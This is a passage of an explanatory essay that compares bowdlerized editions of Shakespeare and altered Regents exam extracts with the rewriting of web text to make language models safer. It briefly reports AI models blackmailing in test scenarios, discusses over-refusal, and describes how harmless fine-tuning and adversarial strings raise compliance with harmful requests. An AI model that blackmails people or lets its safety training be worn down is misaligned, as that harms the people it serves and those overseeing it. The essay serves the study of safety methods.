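# What sanitized editions of books show about rewriting AI training text for values

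## Sanitized books and rewritten training text

Expurgation means removing or changing passages of a work because someone thinks them offensive or harmful. It is also called bowdlerizing, after Thomas and Henrietta Bowdler, the brother and sister who produced *The Family Shakespeare* of 1807. Smithsonian magazine's *The Bowdlers Wanted to Clean Up Shakespeare* dates the verb to the mid-1820s. A sanitized edition is a published version of a book, textbook or translation altered to fit moral or political standards.

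In the 2020s, AI developers began using language models to rewrite text on a far larger scale, to train new language models. Most of this rewriting is meant to make the text cleaner and more varied, but some is meant to shape the new model's values so that it will be less willing to help with harmful requests. The history of altered books suggests what knowledge, nuance and attribution such rewriting might lose, though models learn from text differently than people do, and the comparison holds only in part.

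Sanitized editions come mainly from three settings. Publishers trim classics for families and schools, removing sex, blasphemy and, in more recent editions, racial slurs. School authorities that approve textbooks influence what pupils read about their own country, because publishers that want their orders have a reason to revise the text. Governments with censorship offices control what arrives from abroad. Until 1966, publishers in Franco's Spain had to submit translated novels to the state before printing them. The settings differ in how easily a reader can find the original. Readers could still buy the full Shakespeare when the family edition was on sale, but a reader who knows only Spanish cannot check a Spanish translation against the English.

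### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it goes through a very large body of text, the corpus, and predicts each token (usually a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. The result is a base model, which can plausibly continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining requests. Those habits come mostly from later stages, including fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that show how the model should respond.

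*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection prepared the training text for a model with 501 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers). Reflection started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion documents left after removing exact copies. The web text, excluding pages in other languages, came to 111 trillion tokens, and removing near-duplicates and low-quality pages cut that to 9.7 trillion. With computer code, scientific documents and repeated passes over the better material, the model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens in total. A corpus of that size is too large for anyone to read, so people write rules and instructions, look at samples, and leave the rest to programs.

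### Filtering and rewriting

A developer who dislikes something in the training corpus can filter it or rewrite it. Filtering leaves out all or part of a document, much as a library might decline to buy a novel. In rewriting, a language model produces a new version of the document, like a publisher issuing a cleaned-up edition. The new version replaces the original in the corpus or is added alongside it.

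A filter can only remove text, so any whole document it keeps still contains what its author wrote. A rewriting model can also add sentences that are false or that the original author would reject, and the wording may not reveal the change.

Filtering still discards a lot of good text. Reflection tested a widely used set of quality rules on the mathematical, scientific and programming pages it had decided to keep, and found that the rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group. Those rules look for signs of bad prose, but a crude rule about morals can misfire in the same way. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), citing work from 2020, argues that simply filtering out unsafe text can impoverish a model and leave it unable to handle unsafe inputs. A model trained on no text about poisons, for example, has little to draw on when a user asks about one. The main argument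 for rewriting instead is that it keeps the subject in the corpus and changes only how the text treats it.

### From cleaner text to safer text

Rewriting entered pretraining for practical reasons, not moral ones. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) wanted to get around shortages of computing power and good text. Much of the web is badly written, and repeating the good part more than a few times in training brings diminishing returns. They had a mid-sized model paraphrase C4, a standard collection of web pages, in four styles: simple enough for a toddler, terse and difficult, question and answer, and "in high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They then trained new models on equal parts rewritten and original text.

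Training on a mix of paraphrases and original web text made pretraining about three times as fast and raised the average score on eight tests of general understanding from about 47% to 49%. Maini and colleagues gave the paraphrasing model no more than 300 tokens at a time, because longer passages often lost information when paraphrased. They deliberately used the paraphrases to supplement the original text, not replace it, so that the new models could still handle the typing errors and rough grammar of real users.

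Two years later, rewriting training text is routine. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data (text that a model has generated) "a standard component" of training. They trained a series of small models, each on half rewritten and half original text, and compared rewriting styles by the models' average score on twelve benchmarks. Turning web pages into mathematical word problems did best, at 15.3 points. The best collection of unrewritten web text scored 13.8, and plain paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. The style that helped most thus departs a long way from the original page. That is fine if the aim is a model that does well on tests, but a developer who looks only at benchmark scores has no reason to care whether the new version still reports what the old one did.

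Some released models are trained on trillions of tokens of rewritten text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, for which the data company DatologyAI generated about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web text. The stated aims were new formats, a more instructive tone and denser information. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA applied five rewriting prompts to web pages just below its top grade and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens. In its much larger successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data came mostly from NVIDIA's public collections, including rephrased versions, so NVIDIA's rewriting prompts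 now shape another group's model.

Researchers turned to values when they applied the same tool to harmful pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite unsafe web text as safer narratives, alongside filtering and other measures. Researchers usually judge such work by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. The rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with all the measures combined, so the figure does not show how much of the drop came from rewriting alone.

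The two aims are not sharply separate. A prompt that asks for the English of Wikipedia will probably take the swearing out of a forum post and the anger out of a pamphlet, even if nobody intended a moral change. A model's owner can also describe a change of values as a correction of fact. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reported Musk's announcement on June 20, 2025, that his company's model would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that a new version would then train on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* quoted the stated purpose as "adding missing information and deleting errors", but Musk was also asking users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". The announcement is not evidence that anyone carried out the plan.

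There is little evidence that the models the public uses were trained on text rewritten for values. The clear cases are research models. SafeLM, the public model from the safety pretraining project, has 1.7 billion parameters, about a three-hundredth of the total in Reflection's Beam. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) still relied on SafeLM to study whether safety learned in pretraining can pass to other models. Reflection reports filtering harmful content and personal information out of Beam's pretraining data. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) mentions "careful input data pre-processing and scrutiny", which could mean filtering, rewriting or both. NVIDIA added multiple-choice questions about moral situations to the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Ultra, which adds new material without changing existing documents.

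Anthropic comes closer to rewriting training text for values. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that the company trains its model Claude partly on newly written documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories in which AIs act admirably. In one experiment, such documents cut a model's blackmail rate in test scenarios from 65% to 19%. Anthropic adds these documents after pretraining, and they don't replace anyone's work. In another of the group's methods, Claude does rewrite text to fit the constitution, but the text is its own draft answers rather than an outside author's work. Without that step, misaligned behavior in tests was about nineteen times as frequent.

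None of these accounts describes a deployed model whose developer rewrote existing documents to shape the model's values. But developers disclose so little about their training data that the lack of examples is only weak evidence that nobody does it.

### Five kinds of change

Whatever the motive, a person or a program that alters a text can do a limited number of things to it:

- Cutting takes a passage out and puts nothing in its place. *The Family Shakespeare* has no prostitute in *Henry IV, Part 2*.
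- Softening keeps the passage and makes the words milder. The Bowdlers' edition turns the exclamation "God!" into "Heavens!"
- Altering facts changes what the text states about its subject, as when a history textbook describes a massacre as a battle.
- Removing the source separates the words from their author, date or place of publication, as when a model turns a signed newspaper column of 1962 into an undated paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia.
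- Adding commentary leaves the subject in place and surrounds it with guidance. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes inserting reflections on safety into the text on which a model pretrains.

One edit can be of more than one of these kinds. A translator who writes "servant" for "slave" has softened a word and also changed a character's legal status. A summary always cuts text, and usually drops the source as well. It is still useful to distinguish the kinds because they do different damage and need different checks. Comparing the two texts reveals a cut, for instance, but recognizing an altered fact may take someone who knows the subject.

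### One copy of a book, many documents in a corpus

A reader usually has one copy of a book, and if that copy lacks a scene, the reader won't know about it until somebody mentions it. A model trains on many documents about the same subject, and it may well train on the original too. The 2024 recipe kept one original token for every rewritten one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) keeps each original in the mix with several rewrites of it. The rewrites average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for ordinary documents in the collection, partly because each rewrite is limited to 1,024 tokens. Any single rewrite may omit a good deal, but the model can still learn from the full text. The loss becomes serious when a rewrite replaces the only document on an obscure subject, or when the same thing disappears from every document on a well-known one.

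Scale makes that last case more likely than it would be with books. An editor preparing a classic changes hundreds of lines and can give a reason for each, while a model that produces 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten text writes hundreds of billions of lines from a handful of prompts. Editors of different novels make different mistakes, which a well-read person may notice and compare, but a biased prompt slants every page in the same direction. Niklaus and colleagues found that, for most prompts, using a rewriting model larger than about a billion parameters did not improve test scores further, so developers who judge by those scores have good reason to choose a smaller, cheaper model.

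Developers can also decide how much each text counts in training, whereas a person may read a sanitized novel once and forget half of it. The group behind the German and English model trained on its highest-quality and rephrased web text several times and left out a large pool of medium-quality pages. How much rewritten text displaces the original writing therefore depends on the training mixture as much as on the rewriting.

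People also bring language, memory and experience of the world to a book, and they can notice that part of a story is missing or that the title page is marked "abridged". A base model gets its language and facts from the corpus. It can learn from other documents that sanitized editions exist, but it is trained to predict an unlabeled rewritten page in the same way as any other text.

The purposes also differ. The Bowdlers wanted to protect the people who would hear the plays, while rewriting for safety is mainly meant to protect third parties whom a model might otherwise help someone harm. The model's users never see the rewritten text. They see only how it affects the model's answers, to questions that whoever wrote the rewriting prompt may not have foreseen.

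## How web text is rewritten for safety, step by step

Maini and colleagues, based mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, published the prompts and scoring rules of their safety pretraining project along with its results, so outsiders can follow how a page was processed. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and used two programs to give each page a harm score from 0 to 5. Pages scoring 0 entered the corpus unchanged. A language model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as if for schoolchildren, keeping the harmful subject but adding warnings and moral explanation around it. The researchers call this recontextualization. They used pages scoring 4 or 5 as material for conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then for short moral lessons.

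### How a page gets its score

| Score | Examples from the rubric | What happens to the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities | It enters the corpus unchanged |
| 1 | "Damn" or "hell"; a mention of alcohol; mild romance | A model rewrites it |
| 2 | Sarcasm; mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer; a brief mention of politics or religion | A model rewrites it |
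| 3 | Stereotypes; non-graphic sex; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | A model rewrites it |
| 4 | Slurs; conspiracy theories; detailed advice that could lead to harm | A model turns it into a refusal, then a moral lesson |
| 5 | Hate speech; threats; instructions for illegal acts; private personal details | A model turns it into a refusal, then a moral lesson |

A page gets the score of its highest-scoring part, so one sentence can determine how a long article is treated. The rubric also grades topics and wording more than the writer's purpose. Read literally, it would give any history of Prohibition a score above 0, because such a history has to refer to illegal activity, and would give a 2 to a travel article that mentions in passing what the pilgrims at a shrine believe. The scoring prompt includes a worked example in which someone wants to overthrow the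 government because it is corrupt. The example scores 4 for "illegal activity", and the American Declaration of Independence would presumably score at least as high.

Scoring billions of words with a large commercial model would be expensive, so the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score only a sample. They used those scores as the standard for two cheaper programs: Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters that used the same rubric, and a far smaller classifier they trained on scored examples. When the two programs' scores differed, the researchers used the higher one.

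This combination caught about 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored above 0, but it also flagged many harmless ones. In a test sample of about 3,000 pages, GPT-4o-mini had given 2,548 a score of 0, meaning entirely safe, and the combined scorer put 671 of those higher. Totals calculated from the researchers' full table of results show that the combined scorer placed 833 pages between 1 and 3, the range for rewriting. GPT-4o-mini had scored 600 of these at 0. The combined scorer placed another 269 pages at 4 or 5, but GPT-4o-mini had put only 67 of them in that range and had scored 71 at 0. GPT-4o-mini can be wrong too, and the sample may not match the whole corpus. If it does match, more than a third of the pages lost their original wording, and most of the pages sent for rewriting were harmless by GPT-4o-mini's scores.

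A larger version of the small classifier, used alone, raised fewer false alarms. It flagged only 109 of the harmless pages, but it missed about a third of the harmful ones. The researchers preferred the stricter combination because they wanted as little harmful text as possible to slip into the safe set. That is reasonable for a filter, where a false alarm removes only one page out of a great many. When flagged pages go to a rewriting model instead, a false alarm can add a page to the corpus that treats an innocent subject as dangerous. Most of the rewriting prompts describe the text as being about "a very sensitive topic", whatever its actual subject.

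Some of the models the group tested as scorers made strange mistakes. Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The article opened with a joke about a glowing ball in the sky. A smaller Llama model flagged a regional climate forecast for financial advice and harmful activity, and a small Qwen model flagged a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets for illegal activity. The group chose a different model for the scoring but used Llama 3.1-8B to write the replacement pages.

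### Writing for schoolchildren

Maini and colleagues tried several versions of the rewriting prompt. They first asked a much larger Llama model to summarize the main points of a page, with some context for sensitive themes and without explicit details. They judged the output "overly sanitized" and found it often skipped critical details. In the second version, they asked for a paraphrase with an opening disclaimer. The results handled context better but were sometimes wordy and still left out key points.

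The prompt they liked best asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud. It describes the students as young people with "malleable minds" and warns that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing". It tells the model to keep as much knowledge as possible and drop none of the ideas, but also to use its discretion to filter out harmful ideas, quotes and knowledge, and to avoid lines that might be traumatic. These instructions conflict whenever the harmful thing is itself the information, as in an account of how a fraud worked or what a demagogue said. The prompt has no rule for such cases, so a fairly small model has to decide each one.

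To make the text more varied, the group turned the teacher's script into a set of templates and had the program pick one at random for each page. The published templates cover formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, an inspirational talk, a chat between two friends and a YouTube Kids video. In nearly all of them, the audience or the speakers are middle-school students (roughly 11 to 14 years old), and most include an instruction to end on an uplifting or reassuring note. Because the choice is random, a page about tax evasion is as likely to become a children's video as a textbook chapter. The finished collection, SafeWeb, holds about 100 billion tokens.

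The most consequential instruction may be that every sentence must be safe even out of context. The researchers worried about lines that become propaganda when quoted alone, and a model can indeed learn a sentence and later repeat it without the explanation that followed. But much serious writing depends on sentences that are not safe alone. A historian quotes a slogan and criticizes it in the next sentence, and a philosopher states an opponent's view at full strength before answering it. Under this rule, the rewriting model has to paraphrase the slogan or work a warning into the quotation. An editor who removes an oath from a play can leave the villain's lies alone, but a model that follows this prompt has to change them, because they are unsafe without the scene that exposes them.

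To reduce omissions while developing the prompts, the researchers showed GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, their current prompt and a sample of the output it produced. They asked whether information was missing and how to change the prompt so that less would be lost. They tried texts from Wikipedia as well as from the web collection. These checks don't measure how much the finished rewrites leave out.

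### Refusals and moral lessons

For the worst pages, those scoring 4 or 5, the model invents a conversation instead of rewriting the page faithfully. A user makes a request "containing problematic elements from the original text", and the assistant declines without judging the person, briefly explains what is wrong with the request, and suggests an alternative where there is one. To vary the conversations, the researchers replaced the speakers' labels with personal names or with roles such as student and teacher. They call this collection RefuseWeb.

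In a second step, a model turns each conversation into a short article for a collection called Moral Education. The prompt's instructions are to focus on the ethical principle, keep the particular request in the background, and make the article look as if it "could naturally appear on educational websites". Neither prompt includes an instruction to keep any facts. Maini and colleagues nevertheless describe the lessons as a way to avoid the gaps in knowledge that come from excluding harmful content. The lessons may well teach a model why fraud is wrong, but they are unlikely to preserve what a page reported about a particular fraud.

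That is no great loss for a page of threats. But the category also includes detailed medical, legal or financial advice that could lead to harm, and pages about extremist beliefs and conspiracy theories, with no stated exception for writers who are exposing them. The scorer also puts harmless pages in this category by mistake, and such a page then becomes the source of a harmful request that its author never made.

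### What happened to the original pages

The rewritten pages apparently replaced the originals. The researchers do not say so explicitly, but the order of their experiments suggests it, since they first cut the web text down to pages scoring 0 and then added the rewrites. The names of the released models are consistent with this. One name on the project's download page, locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, combines "score0", "rephrase123" and "ref45", which presumably stand for untouched pages scoring 0, rewrites of pages scoring 1 to 3, and refusals based on the rest.

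Some versions also return harmful originals to the corpus with warning tags scattered through them. In the versions without tags, the model learns about a flagged page's subject only from the rewrite and any unflagged pages that cover it. The 2024 paraphrasing recipe, by contrast, kept half of the text original.

The group defends its approach by comparing the model to children, who first encounter violence and injustice in settings that adults control. It writes, "Safety is not about censorship." The comparison is incomplete, because a pupil who reads a school edition at twelve can read the full text at twenty, but the untagged versions of the model have no such second stage.

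### The effect on harmful requests

A step-by-step experiment separates the effects of the measures behind the headline drop in attack success to 8.4%. For each step, the researchers pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a different selection of text. The released version, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model card.

Every model then went through the usual fine-tuning on conversations, including examples of refusals. At that point they all looked safe, with an attack success rate of 1.6% after ordinary pretraining and 0.7% after safety pretraining. So the researchers fine-tuned the models once more, on grade-school arithmetic problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this is known to make models less likely to refuse, and many customers do it when they adapt a model to their own work. The rates below were measured after the arithmetic fine-tuning.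 The last column is the average score on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewrites added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added as well | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral lessons added as well | 23.0% | 42.9% |

The paper's text gives the last attack success rate as 20.0%, but two of its charts give 23.0%, which is therefore more likely to be correct. The text also states that the moral lessons produced the largest gain, which is wrong with either figure. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points from the filtered model, refusals lowered it by another 8.5, and moral lessons lowered it by 2.1, or 5.1 if 20.0% is correct. The warning tags and a way of generating text that uses them then lowered the rate to about 8%.

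Rewriting did help, but the gain over the raw web was only 5.2 points. More surprisingly, the model trained on only the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on all the pages. Maini and colleagues attribute this to its lack of exposure to unsafe material. The explanation is plausible, and the result is the main evidence for rewriting over plain filtering. But they do not report repeating any of the pretraining runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a five-point difference is due to chance.

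The experiment also lacks a comparison that would show why rewriting works. The rewrites put flagged subjects back into the corpus and surrounded them with warnings. Nobody trained a model on the original pages scoring 0 to 3, leaving out only the worst, or on a neutral paraphrase of the flagged pages with no moral explanation. If either model had done as well, the benefit would have come from knowing about the subjects, and the rewrites would not have needed the imaginary classroom.

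General ability barely changed, although the trivia score fell slightly. The researchers are not entirely consistent about whether the safer models refuse too much. They mention "modest impacts on helpfulness" in the introduction, but in the results they report no apparent loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests about harmful or controversial subjects.

*Beyond Safe Data*, from a group at Tsinghua University, argues that a model can develop unsafe behavior from text that looks benign, so cleaning up harmful pages cannot be enough. In the group's own comparison, in a setting called MedSafetyWorld, inserting short safety reflections between the sentences of the corpus prevented unsafe behavior better than filtering or rewriting did.

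### When to introduce the rewritten text

The original project used its rewritten text from the first day of training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked whether introducing it later would work better. All five authors had worked on the original project, and they kept its datasets, model size and total of 600 billion tokens. They added the rewrites and refusals at the start of training, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model trained only on safe pages. They ran the experiment with and without the warning tags.

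The best time to introduce the rewritten text depended on how the finished model generates text. Ordinarily, the program picks each token at random from the ten that the model rates most likely. With this method, base models were safest when the rewritten text was introduced after 20% or 60% of training, while after the arithmetic fine-tuning, a start at around 20% was best. SafeBeam, the alternative, keeps several possible continuations going and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to a warning tag. It worked best when training included the tags and rewrites from the start, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tags mark. But against attacks that add a computer-optimized string of characters to the request, models using SafeBeam held up better with a later start.

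Sam and colleagues tentatively suggest that waiting helps under ordinary generation because a model that already understands language and the world may learn the safety material more deeply, while one trained on it too early may learn only shallow rules. Their experiment can't confirm this, because models that start later also get less rewritten text. They acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter too because more rewritten text did not consistently make a model safer. However, there could be a best amount, beyond which more classroom scripts do harm. Separating the effects of timing and amount would require training models on the same amount of rewritten text at different times.

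Training on safe pages alone gave the worst safety results in both studies, though at different stages. In the first study, the model trained that way complied most often after the arithmetic fine-tuning. In the second, it was the least safe base model under ordinary generation. It also averaged 36.1% on seven general tests, compared with 37.2% for the model trained on rewritten text from the start, and most of the gap came from a trivia test. The second study confirms the first less strongly than a study by a new team with new data would.

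Every model began with the safe pages, so the schedule also leaves out both training on the raw web first and the rewritten version afterward, and the reverse order. A developer who wanted a model to learn both what people actually wrote and how to treat it would want to know how those orders compare.

### What nobody checked

All these models are tiny by current standards, which affects what the safety tests measure. Maini and colleagues print some harmful answers from a similar 1.7-billion-parameter model that had no safety pretraining, including a rambling poem in praise of the Nazi party and a plan for a campaign that ridicules overweight people. Such answers are offensive but take no expertise, so the attack success rate at this size mostly measures whether a model complies with a harmful request. With a much larger model, the more pressing concern is whether its answers would help a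 criminal, and the effect of rewriting on that is unknown.

After fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model harmful requests from four standard collections and had another model judge whether it complied. *Can Native Safety Travel?* uses the same four collections and cautions that its results "describe behavior under the tested protocols" and do not guarantee safety in use. None of these collections would show whether a model has learned a child's version of a war, or treats ordinary political disagreement as a sensitive topic. Given the rubric and the prompts, those are the likelier side effects of this rewriting.

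Maini and colleagues don't report checking the finished rewrites against their sources, which is the omission that matters most for the comparison with sanitized books. They did count phrases from 14 categories of harm before and after rewriting, and the counts fell substantially. But the phrase lists are crude. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", "give up" and "do it yourself", so referring readers to a suicide hotline can raise a page's measured harm, and removing the reference can lower it.

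Checking whether rewrites are faithful to their originals need not take much work. For *VEILED-SH* (2026), a dataset for testing how well programs recognize veiled talk of self-harm, researchers had models rewrite forum posts as other kinds of message, such as a chat with a counselor, while preserving the meaning, the facts and the degree of risk. Two of the researchers then reviewed 180 rewrites each and estimated that 10.1% failed to preserve how serious the original was. The model that wrote SafeWeb was instead told to make harsh material gentler, so its failure rate could easily be higher. Comparing a few hundred of its pages with the originals would give a first estimate.

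## What is lost when passages are cut

Burden (2006), in *Pre-Victorian Prudery*, compared the 1818 edition of *The Family Shakespeare* with the edition Thomas Bowdler worked from, and her list of his changes fills about 240 pages. Many of the cuts are only a few words long, but how much a reader loses depends less on the length of a cut than on what the missing words contributed to the play.

### The Family Shakespeare

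The first edition of 1807, mainly Henrietta's work, left out about a tenth of the text, according to Oxford Dictionaries, as cited by Smithsonian magazine. Burden found that Henrietta cut some inoffensive passages because she thought them dull, and that Thomas restored these in 1818, when he added sixteen more plays.

The prostitute cut from *Henry IV, Part 2* is Doll Tearsheet, who keeps company with the fat old knight Falstaff at a London tavern. Falstaff jokes his way through two plays, but he admits to Doll that he is old. Cutting her because she is a prostitute also removes the person he confides in during one of his few serious moments.

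The cuts in *Othello* do more damage. Desdemona, the daughter of the senator Brabantio, has secretly married the Black general Othello. In the original, Iago, who hates Othello, goes to Brabantio's house at night and shouts that "an old black ram / Is tupping your white ewe", and then that the couple are "making the beast with two backs". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, Bowdler cut the line about the ram and the ewe and changed the second taunt to "your daughter and the Moor are now together".

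The new line reports the elopement accurately but removes Iago's method. In the original, Iago disgusts Desdemona's father, Brabantio, with an image of animals mating, one black and one white, before Brabantio has learned any facts. In the family edition, Brabantio flies into a rage at a plain piece of news. He seems merely hot-tempered, or a bigot who needed no provocation, and Iago seems little more than a messenger. Later in the play, Iago manipulates Othello in much the same way, using images of Desdemona's supposed infidelity in place of evidence. A reader who missed the first demonstration is less likely to recognize the second. Bowdler himself doubted that cutting could make the play fit for family reading, and he advised moving it "from the parlour to the cabinet", meaning from the family sitting room to a private study.

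Elsewhere, a cut aimed at a rude word also removed an idea. In *Troilus and Cressida*, the foul-mouthed Thersites sums up the cause of the Trojan War as "a cuckold, and a whore", and calls it a good quarrel to bleed to death over. Burden's list shows that Thomas cut the whole remark, removing one of the play's bluntest judgments on the war. In *King Lear*, Edmund is still illegitimate, but his speech defending children conceived outside marriage is missing, along with much of his reason for turning on his family.

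A cut can also make the lines around it harder to understand. Near the end of *The Merchant of Venice*, Gratiano jokes about catching a young clerk in bed with his wife. Thomas removed the bed and the threat but kept the words "let me not take him then". Burden points out that these words no longer make much sense. Henrietta had removed the entire exchange, which was a larger cut but left the text more coherent.

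The widely repeated claim that the 1807 edition turned Ophelia's suicide in *Hamlet* into an accidental drowning is doubtful. Smithsonian magazine reports it, again following Oxford Dictionaries, and Index on Censorship repeats it along with a wrong count of the plays. In Shakespeare's own text, Queen Gertrude already describes an accident, in which a branch broke and Ophelia fell into the brook. The suspicion of suicide comes afterward, from the gravediggers and from the priest who limits her funeral rites. An editor could make the accident more certain by cutting those later remarks, but would not need to change the queen's account. Smithsonian magazine does not quote a changed line, so its claim is weak evidence of what the Bowdlers did.

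The best-known defense of the edition came from the poet Algernon Charles Swinburne, who argued that nobody had served Shakespeare better than the man who made it possible to give the plays to intelligent and imaginative children. The defense is persuasive if the alternative was no Shakespeare at all, as it was for many girls. In *The sanitized Shakespeare of Mary Lamb and Henrietta Bowdler*, Yarn places the edition among books meant to widen access to the plays, at a time when a father or brother usually decided what a girl could read.

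The standard of decency changed after the Bowdlers' edition, however. Yarn describes a later editor, Rosa Baughan, who thought they had cut too little. In her version for girls, published in 1863 and 1871, *Hamlet* takes up fifteen pages and *Romeo and Juliet* nine. She also cut most of the comedy because she believed her readers would not appreciate it.

### The New York Regents exams

New York State required public high school students to take its Regents exam in English to graduate. The exam printed extracts from well-known writers and asked questions about them. Jeanne Heifetz, the mother of a high school senior, noticed that an extract from a book by Anne Lamott did not match her own copy. *The Elderly Man and the Sea?* (Kleinfield, 2002), published in the New York Times, reported what she found when she checked the other extracts.

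Heifetz went through ten exams from the previous three years, which contained 30 passages. She found significant changes in 19 and minor ones in four. One short story and four poems were intact, and she did not investigate the remaining two passages, which she did not consider literary. The exams used an ellipsis to mark a cut only once. The passages still carried their authors' names, though none of the authors or publishers she contacted had agreed to the changes.

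Two of the examples show how differently a cut can work:

- **Isaac Bashevis Singer.** The extract came from *In My Father's Court*, a memoir of Jewish life in Poland, as City Journal's *Expurgated Exams* (2002) notes. "Most Jewish women" became "Most women", and "even the Polish schools were closed" became "even the schools were closed".
- **Anton Chekhov.** In "The Upheaval", a wealthy woman strip-searches her household staff to find a missing brooch. The exam left out the search and then asked students to use the story in an essay on human dignity.

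One of the small Singer cuts removed an adjective, which turned a statement about the women of one community into a statement about women in general. Singer never made that claim, and it may well be false. The Chekhov cut didn't change any of the remaining sentences, but it removed the event the essay question was about.

Another passage, from John Holt's *Learning All the Time*, explained why Suzuki violin teaching differs between Japan and the United States. The exam omitted some of the reasons and then asked about the differences. It also cut the racial references from a passage in Annie Dillard's memoir about her visits to a library in a Black neighborhood, where she was almost the only white visitor. Dillard wrote to the state that the result was "neither mine nor true to my lived experience".

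The state's education department defended the changes by saying that no student should feel uncomfortable during a test. That reason has some merit, because a student in an exam cannot put the passage down and read something else. But the department could have chosen other passages, because a Singer passage with its mentions of Jews removed tests reading no better than a text that never mentioned them. High schools across the state also used the altered versions for test preparation, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU).

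The state's education commissioner, Richard Mills, ordered the practice stopped on June 4, 2002. Brookings' *Educational Insensitivity* (2002) reported that passages would now be unchanged except for length. But a later article by Schwartz, for the booksellers' association, pointed to works altered on the June and August exams that year. The June exams may already have been at the printer when Mills gave the order. The new rule also still allowed cuts for length, which can remove a passage's point as thoroughly as censorship. An editor could have cut the search from the Chekhov story to save space.

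### Which sentences a filter flags

New York's reviewers read the passages they cut, but the filters that developers use on training text often work from a list of words, regardless of what the sentence is about. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four of these filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms, and two programs trained to recognize abusive language.

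The researchers took 102,727 English web documents, picked out sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin, and ran the filters on them. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, they compared how often each filter flagged mentions of different groups of people. The clearest differences came from the list of sexual terms, which developers used to build C4, the web collection that Maini and colleagues later paraphrased.

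| People mentioned | Share flagged by the list of sexual terms |
|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% |
| Men | 47.3% |
| Women | 61.4% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% |

Every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one filter, so the figures do not show that the list removes three-quarters of all web sentences about transgender people. The audit also looked at whom each sentence mentions, not who wrote it, so it cannot show whose writing the filters exclude. Part of the difference may come from subject matter. For example, if web pages mention Central American women mostly in sexual advertising, a list of sexual terms will flag those mentions even if it flags little other writing about the region. Some of the other filters also gave different results. One of the trained programs flagged only 0.4% of the Central American mentions, and the list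 of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

Two linguistics students read 500 sentences, some flagged by the filters and some passed, to judge whether the flagged ones deserved removal. They would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences. These included an explanation of how a doctor scrapes a wart to examine it, which one filter had marked as toxic, and a critic's remark about how badly audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman singing frankly about sex. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% can't be generalized to all filtered text. The students also disagreed on about 15% of the sentences. Still, a filter seems unlikely to be working well if people would restore most of what it removes, even in a sample of hard cases.

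The audit judged single sentences, but C4's filter dropped a whole page if it contained one listed word. A long article about the singer could therefore disappear because of one sentence. It is as if the Bowdlers had left out all of *Troilus and Cressida* because of Thersites's foul language.

### Cutting documents or cutting words

Developers can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medical knowledge as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to produce models that lacked it but retained knowledge of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

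A small program labeled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. In one version of token filtering, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was never trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaced each medical token.

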